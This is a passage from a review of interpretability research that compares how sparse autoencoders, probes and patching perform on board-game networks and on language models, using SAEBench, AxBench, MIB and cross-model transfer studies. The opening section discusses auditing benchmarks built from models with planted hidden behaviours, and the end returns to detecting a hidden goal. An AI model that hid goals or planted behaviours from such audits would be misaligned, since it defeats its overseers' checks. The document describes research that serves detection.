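| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | No | No, though some models mix in unrelated data | Yes | Yes |
| AuditBench | No | No, four kinds of narrow fine-tuning | Yes, including strong ones | Yes |
| Pando | Yes, at least 95% accuracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Yes | Partly, through one method in seven | Yes | For two tools of four |

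Szablewski and colleagues come closest to meeting all four conditions, but with harmless quirks in models far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B.

These tests should also measure false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right, but the auditor of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find. With honesty steering, models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Tests could measure false alarms directly by including some models with nothing planted and counting how often a tool leads the investigator to report a problem in them.

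## Whether results from games carry over to large language models

Games are a good place to test methods for large language models only if a method's performance on games helps predict its performance on language. There is little direct evidence on this, because researchers have rarely scored the same methods in both settings. Methods have also mostly moved from language-model research to games. For example, Du and colleagues used patching to study Go, and Lin and colleagues used transcoders and sparse attention to study chess.

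Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer the best comparison. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues scored them on chess and Othello models and found that SAEs recovered much of the board, but less than linear probes did. Several teams have since scored SAEs on language models.

### SAEBench and the board-game scores

Without a checklist like the ones for board games, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, used eight other measures.

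| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and use the description to predict where it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features identify a labelled concept, such as the language of a document |
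| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature has gaps where a more specific one has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact about a city or person and leave the others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some features removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender |
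| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's features harms only the probe for that concept |

SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs of seven types, trained on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Developers had mostly tried to improve reconstruction for a given number of active features, but SAEs that did better at this did not reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features at several levels at once, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other types but did best on five of the eight measures when about 40 to 200 features were active at a time.

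Only three of the seven types also appeared in the board-game study. Two are the standard SAE and the gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The third uses *p*-annealing, a training method that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in the board-game paper. It replaces the usual penalty, the sum of the feature strengths *h*, with the sum of *h*ᵖ, and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training. At *p* = 1, the penalty on a feature with strength 4 is 16 times as large as on one with strength 0.25. At *p* = 0.2, it is less than twice as large, so the total penalty is closer to a count of active features.

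On chess and Othello, *p*-annealed SAEs did better than standard ones and about as well as gated ones. On Gemma, both newer types again beat the standard SAE on most measures of whether features keep concepts apart. Unlike on the games, the two newer types differed from each other, with *p*-annealing consistently better on feature absorption and the gated type better on loss recovered.

This is weak evidence that rankings carry over. The standard SAE would come last of the three types a third of the time by chance, and researchers had designed the other two to improve on it. A proper test would apply the board-game scores to all seven types, which would give 21 pairs to compare with SAEBench instead of three. Both teams published their code, so the test would not need new methods.

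Larger dictionaries did better on the two board-game scores, but this result carried over only in part to Gemma. There, increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but for most dictionary types it made absorption worse and concepts harder to separate.

Results from synthetic data carried over less well. In one of the data settings in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, TopK SAEs did far better than Matryoshka SAEs, but on Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs beat TopK SAEs on most measures.

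Rankings did not carry over fully even between the two language models. Matryoshka SAEs were better at removing spurious correlations on Gemma, but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. The chess and Othello models are smaller still, so size may explain some of the apparent differences between games and language.

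### AxBench and the value of simple baselines

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well SAEs and simpler methods detect a concept in a text and steer a model to express it. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features in two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters. For each concept, they used a language model to help build 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

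They scored detection by the area under the ROC curve. For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept (*c*), how well it followed the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it was (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 ÷ (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly.

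| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with labelled examples used to pick the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. It takes almost no computation and beat SAEs on both tasks. For steering, asking for the concept in a prompt beat every other method.

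In AxBench, using labels to choose the SAE feature raised the SAE detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a suitable feature that the published descriptions did not identify. Choosing features this way also makes the test more like the board-game coverage score, which uses labels to find the best feature for each property. But a classifier that used only word counts, and no activations, reached 0.914. Detection in AxBench is therefore partly a test of vocabulary, and a high score is weak evidence about what the model represents.

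The linear probe is a clearer case of a method whose success in games did not carry over. In Othello, Nanda and colleagues added a probe's direction to the activations and changed a disc's colour with almost no errors. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that the probe was nearly the best method for detection but nearly the worst for steering. Differences between the tests could explain this. The Othello edit has to change only the next move, whereas the edited model in AxBench has to produce up to 128 tokens of sensible text. Nanda and colleagues also edited many layers, while Wu and colleagues edited one.

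Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the automatic feature labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

### Tests on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of SAEs on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts of a different kind from the training data. A baseline linear probe on the model's ordinary activations did better than the SAEs. The team found that linear probes were very effective and needed little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, it gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

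In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which SAEs might still have an advantage because labels are scarce or unreliable. SAEs at first seemed to help find misleading correlations, spot poor-quality datasets and train probes that read several tokens, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. According to a related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. The researchers had hoped SAEs would do better, which makes the negative result more credible.

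The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tests whether methods find the parts of a language model that cause its behaviour. It covers four tasks and five models in two tracks. In the first track, methods identify the circuit behind a task and are scored on how much of the model's behaviour circuits of different sizes preserve. In the second, methods locate where the model stores a variable that the task depends on. A method passes if changing the variable at that place changes the model's output as expected.

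In MIB's second track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which uses supervised training to find the directions that encode the variable. SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons. This result is less favorable to SAEs than the board-game one, where they were clearly of some use, but the tests differ. The board-game scores measure whether a feature is active when a property is present, while MIB measures whether the feature controls the output.

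The first track of MIB allows a second comparison of rankings, this time with those from the small networks of InterpBench, where plain edge attribution patching did badly. In MIB, attribution methods were among the best, along with methods that learn which components to keep. This fits Gupta and colleagues' suspicion that small gradients in the InterpBench networks handicapped attribution methods. Discarding these methods because of the InterpBench results would have been a mistake.

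Entrants in a later competition improved on MIB's original results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports gains from combining several circuit-finding methods and from filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Methods with nonlinear components substantially improved the scores for locating variables. This last result matters for SAEs, which assume that each feature is a single direction.

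### Which rankings agree

The comparisons between games and language models give mixed answers.

| Comparison | Board games | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or SAE for reading a known property | Probe far ahead | Probe ahead, but only slightly if labels pick the SAE feature |
| Standard or newer SAE types | Newer types ahead | Newer types ahead on most measures |
| *p*-annealed or gated SAEs | About equal | Depends on the measure |
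| Small or large dictionaries | Large ones ahead | Depends on the measure |
| Adding a probe's direction to change the output | Worked almost perfectly in Othello | Among the weakest methods in AxBench |

The first row is the most useful. In 2024, the chess and Othello scores showed a large gap between SAEs and probes, and a year later three teams found a similar gap in language models. The board-game result was a good reason to require a probe as a baseline. But supervised probes have an advantage outside games too, so researchers could perhaps have expected the gap in language models without the game results.

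Recent work has weakened the case against SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) retested SAEs on AxBench, using a supervised procedure to select and label their features. SAEs had scored 0.165 in the original benchmark, compared with 0.615 for LoRA. With the new procedure, they came close to LoRA's reference score. Contrary to earlier work, the paper also found that having very few active features may not be crucial for steering.

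The new result suggests that SAE dictionaries contain directions that steer well and that the earlier procedures failed to find them. But SAEs still did not beat prompting, which scored 0.894 in the original comparison. The result also depends on labels, although the main attraction of SAEs is that they don't need any. SAEs did poorly in most of the tests with planted behaviours, so the improvement is limited to one kind of task.

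### Planning in a rhyming couplet

The evidence for look-ahead in chess came from probes and patching. In Sokoban, researchers also inserted a different plan and saw the agent follow it.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported similar evidence from a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, after using transcoder features to trace how it wrote rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to end the second line with "habit". Inserting a feature for an unrelated word, "green", led it to end the line with "green".

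This meets the standard of the Sokoban tests in one important respect, since the edit replaced one plan with another and the behaviour changed to match. The words leading up to the end of the line also changed, so the planned word affected more than its own position. This would be hard to explain if the model chose each word without regard to how the line would end.

Planning a rhyme, however, doesn't require anticipating an opponent's reply, as planning in chess does. The model can settle on "rabbit" because it rhymes and fits the topic, without working out the consequences of that choice. Chess also gives researchers more ways to check the result. Jenner and colleagues could select positions with one winning line and know which square to examine, whereas a couplet has many acceptable endings. The rhyme experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can choose a goal in advance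 and write towards it, but much weaker evidence that it compares the consequences of different actions.

The two cases do suggest that similar experiments work in both settings. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner writes that he had expected to need new techniques but found that standard patching and probing were enough. Most of the new work went into choosing the inputs. He recommends using a weaker model to discard easy cases, as his team did with chess puzzles, and thinks this could be useful in other domains. With language models, a researcher could keep only the prompts that a large model answers correctly but a small one gets wrong.

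### Language models trained on Tic-Tac-Toe

Researchers can also combine the two settings by training a language model on a game. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Tic-Tac-Toe to three small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Tic-Tac-Toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can calculate the best moves in every one.

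The trained models chose a best move in 27–76% of positions. The untrained models did so in 0.4–8.0%, even when forced to use the required answer format. The gains depended on the form of the input. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when a drawing of the board in text characters replaced a description in ordinary language. When a board was rotated or reflected, the models chose the corresponding move only a little more than half the time.

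Nagar and Tan then trained probes on the activations from before and after reinforcement learning. Even before reinforcement learning, the probes could perfectly read whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether a position was legal. Probes for the strategic situation (for example, whether the player must block) and for the symmetry class of the board did less well, and reinforcement learning hardly changed their scores. It did make the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that the models learned to rely more on information already in the prompt and did not develop new strategic concepts.

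Their patching experiment complicates this conclusion. They ran the best model on 100 pairs of boards whose best moves differed and copied activations from one board's run into the other's. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The change in the middle layers therefore doesn't determine the move, at least at the token they patched, and can't by itself explain why the models play better.

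The models also beat random legal play by a wider margin in complicated positions. When at least five moves were legal, the best model chose correctly 63.6% of the time, against 39.2% for random play. When only one or two were legal, the figures were 83.1% and 76.0%. A model that had only learned to detect finished lines and count pieces would probably not show this pattern.

The chess experiments tested for look-ahead by probing for future moves, which Nagar and Tan did not do. They measured activations at the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed planning that happens while the model writes out its reasoning. These differences limit the comparison with Leela Chess Zero. A small language model that has learned a simple game from reward may not plan, but failing to find seven chosen concepts is not enough to show that it doesn't.

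### Carrying tools from one language model to another

Interpretability results may carry over well between language models, even if few carry over from games. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this with 11 language models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they applied a tool from one model to the other.

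The three tools were a direction that makes a model refuse requests, a direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones, and a probe for positive or negative sentiment. To carry a tool across, the researchers ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then applied the map to the tool. For refusal and correctness, they measured recovery:

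recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect with no tool) ÷ (effect of the model's own tool − effect with no tool)

For example, if a model's own refusal direction makes it refuse 50% of harmless requests instead of none, and the carried direction makes it refuse 27%, the recovery is 54%. The table gives averages over pairs. For sentiment, it gives the probe's accuracy, compared with an average of 89.5% for the models' own probes.

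| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC science questions | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the tool's own task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
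| None (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

A negative figure means the tool made the model's answers worse. For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to reach 102%. A direction from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 101% of the strength of the larger model's own direction. Transfer worked as well between model families as within them.

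These results are strong, and the controls make it unlikely that just any large change to the activations would have had the same effect. The results suggest that the models represent refusal, correctness and sentiment in corresponding ways. The practical gain for refusal is small because a researcher could build the direction in the new model from the same prompts. For correctness and sentiment, the transferred tools did better than anything the researchers could build from the new model without labels.

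However, all 11 models are transformers trained on human text and then to follow instructions, so they belong to one family in this broader sense. The study included no game-playing networks, and fitting the map requires giving both models the same prompts, which a chess engine cannot read. The study shows that a finished tool can move between language models, but it does not show whether a method that passes a test on Othello will produce good tools for language models.

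A map between two language models, fitted only to mathematics problems, carried almost nothing over to refusal. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a score for how much of a tool's direction the map's training data covers. Across more than 16,000 runs, low coverage was associated with poor recovery. If the match between two language models has to be checked in the region where the tool operates, a match between a game network and a language model needs at least as much checking.

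### Objections to games as tests

A method might work in Othello because the rules give every square a definite state, which makes for clean labels and clean features. Language has no such fixed rules, which is a good reason to discount successes in games. It is a weaker reason to discount failures, because when a method misses much of an exactly defined board, the cause can't be a vaguely defined domain. The SAEs' poor coverage in chess was such a failure, and it foreshadowed their trouble with language.

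The board-game checklist also contains only yes-or-no properties, and none of its piece positions is a special case of another. In language, many concepts contain others, and SAEBench gives the example that every pig is a mammal. To keep few features active, an SAE may learn one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs", which then has an unexplained gap. The checklist could not have revealed this fault, but adding nested properties, such as "a knight on f3" and "any piece on f3", would be an easy improvement.

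Language benchmarks are more realistic than games, but many are not much more complete. AxBench labels each text as containing a concept or not, and several SAEBench measures use lists of professions and topics. Karvonen and colleagues concede that such measures cover only a small part of what a language model represents.

Some game networks have a different architecture from language models. A finding that depends on activations laid out like the board, such as the path channels in Sokoban, will not help much with a transformer that reads text. This matters less for Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess models, which are transformers that predict the next token, as language models do. But Jenner's team had to build much of its own software before it could run standard experiments on Leela Chess Zero, even though that network is also a transformer.

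Jenner judged his chess results "only mildly useful for AI safety". He was worried about learned search partly because a system might search for ways to achieve an explicit goal, which someone might then find or replace. He did not expect Leela to contain such a goal and thought it very unlikely that its search could be redirected to a different goal. He also doubted that a vague overall understanding of a network would be useful by itself, since probes might find the safety-relevant parts more easily.

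His judgement is about the value of knowing how Leela plays chess. Games can still be useful for finding out which methods work, and he was more positive about that, although he thought his team had made little progress on understanding Leela's algorithms. He was surprised by how easy it was to find good evidence of look-ahead without understanding those algorithms. Researchers who use the same experiments on language models may likewise find clear evidence that a model plans long before they can explain how it does so.

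### Judging methods on realistic tasks

In 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued more broadly that researchers should judge their methods on proxy tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts of an unfamiliar kind. On this view, a method that explains an Othello network well but detects harmful prompts less accurately than a linear probe does not yet justify further research. A probe that takes little compute and detects them well is a success even if it explains very little.

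The history of SAEs supports much of this. Researchers spent years improving reconstruction, but the improvements did not reliably help with anything else. Testing SAEs on a practical task with a strong baseline would have exposed the problem sooner.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should say which decision a finding would change, test that decision on large models and realistic data, and compare the result with prompting and fine-tuning. They think simplified settings are valuable as controlled tests but warn that the results may not transfer. They also defend exploratory research with no immediate use, including the indirect-object study.

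Proxy tasks can't fully replace games, because they measure whether a method is useful but usually can't show whether its explanation is true. In AxBench, for example, prompting had the best steering score but explains nothing about the model. Someone checking whether a model is hiding a goal needs an explanation they can trust, so a test with a known answer is still valuable.

A single study can also meet both standards. Orgad and colleagues list Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero as an example of interpretability that led to a concrete, tested action, because Schut's team used concepts from inside the network to teach grandmasters. The task was realistic for chess players, even though it came from a game.
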